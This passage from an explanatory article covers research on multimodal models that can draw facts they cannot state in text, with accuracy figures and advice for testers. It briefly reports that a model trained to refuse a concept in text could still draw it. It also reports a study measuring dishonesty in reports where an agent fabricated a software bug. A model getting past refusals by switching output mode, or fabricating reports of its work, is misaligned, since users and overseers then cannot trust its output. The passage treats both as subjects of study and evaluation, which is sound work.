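The J-space suggests that a model could draw a number without being able to say it if the number is in a form that affects pictures but has little effect on words. However, asking for a line's length was enough to bring it into the J-space, whereas asking SenseNova-U1 for a jersey number did not produce the right answer. Researchers could apply the lens to a unified model and check whether the number appears when the model reads the player's name.

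The lens can't work the same way on a pure diffusion model, whose outputs are pixels. One could calculate how the model's activations affect the picture on average, but someone would still have to name the resulting directions. Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models that can generate images could develop a visual component to their J-space. Such a model might reason with visual content it can't put into words, but this is untested.

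### How much a wrong answer tells us

The percentages from the jersey study allow a rough estimate of how well a wrong answer in text predicts whether a model can draw the same fact. After training that combined drawing and writing in one response, Li and colleagues tested each model on 175 facts whose values it had seen only in pictures.

| | Drew correctly, all facts | Drew correctly, if text answer was right | Drew correctly, if text answer was wrong |
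|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 46% | 53% | 43% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 57% | 88% | 45% |

SenseNova-U1 draws correctly 57% of the time overall, 88% of the time when its answer is right, and still 45% of the time when its answer is wrong. For the other two models, a wrong answer changes the chance of a correct drawing by five percentage points or less. These figures are rough because they combine seven kinds of fact and count some lucky drawings. They also concern wrong answers, so they don't show whether a model is more or less reliable when it says it doesn't know.

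Testers should therefore use every kind of output a model has. For example, a company checking whether its model has memorised a private person's face from training photographs should ask for pictures and compare them with the photographs, because a model that can't describe the person might still draw them. Text tests should include multiple-choice questions as well as open ones, because BAGEL could pick an object's name from a list when it could not produce the name itself. If a model can draw while it answers, testers should let it, because drawing recovered some of the jersey numbers.

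Safety tests also need to cover both text and images. In a case study by Aerni and colleagues, a model trained to refuse a concept only in text could still draw it.

Testers with access to a model's activations can use a probe or a trained reader to look for content that appears in no output, though failing to find it proves little. Outsiders can't run such tests on closed models like ChatGPT. If a closed model doesn't produce the content in either text or pictures, they should conclude only that they couldn't find it.

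### Would training the models to report be enough?

Perhaps these models describe their drawings badly only because nobody trained them to. Developers train unified models to describe pictures they are shown, but rarely to describe what they would draw. The jersey study partly supports this, because practice with half of the badges helped SenseNova-U1 state the shapes of the others.

The same practice did not help with the other jersey numbers or book titles, even though the models could answer most questions about the players and books they had practised on. A lack of practice therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the models practised on only 25 players and 25 books, and much more practice might work.

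The objection is harder to sustain for text-only models. Developers train them extensively to answer factual questions, but Gekhman and colleagues still found correct answers that the probe ranked first and the model never generated.

Training a model to report its internal content can also change that content. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, on reports about work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" became more prominent in the J-space. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. The training had changed the model's internal content and behaviour as well as its ability to reflect. Similarly, if further training enabled SenseNova-U1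 to state jersey numbers, that would not show that the numbers had been available to its text side before the training.

Reports can also be fluent and wrong. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. People have similar trouble explaining their own choices. Training on explanations that people wrote could easily make a model's reports more convincing without making them more accurate.

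### Deception and experience

A wrong description of something a model can draw is not evidence of deception. Gekhman and colleagues use "hidden" to mean that one score is higher than another, not that the model is concealing anything. ChatGPT-5's mistakes about film posters look like ordinary guesses, and nothing in the experiment suggests a motive for them.

The gap also doesn't show whether a model experiences the pictures it draws. It may seem to resemble blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing. Gurnee and colleagues make this comparison for line lengths that a model uses without representing them in the J-space. But blindsight researchers rely on the patient's report as evidence of what the patient is aware of, and it is unclear whether an image model's reports are reliable.

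Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how their findings relate to subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings show neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience. In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, by contrast, being conscious of something simply means that it has become available for report, reasoning and other uses. Even by that definition, a model would probably not be conscious of a jersey number that it can only draw.

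A model's own descriptions of experience don't settle the question either. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest content in the J-space, the models described their own processing in more detached, mechanical language. Their descriptions of an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way, so the effect was not specific to reports about themselves.
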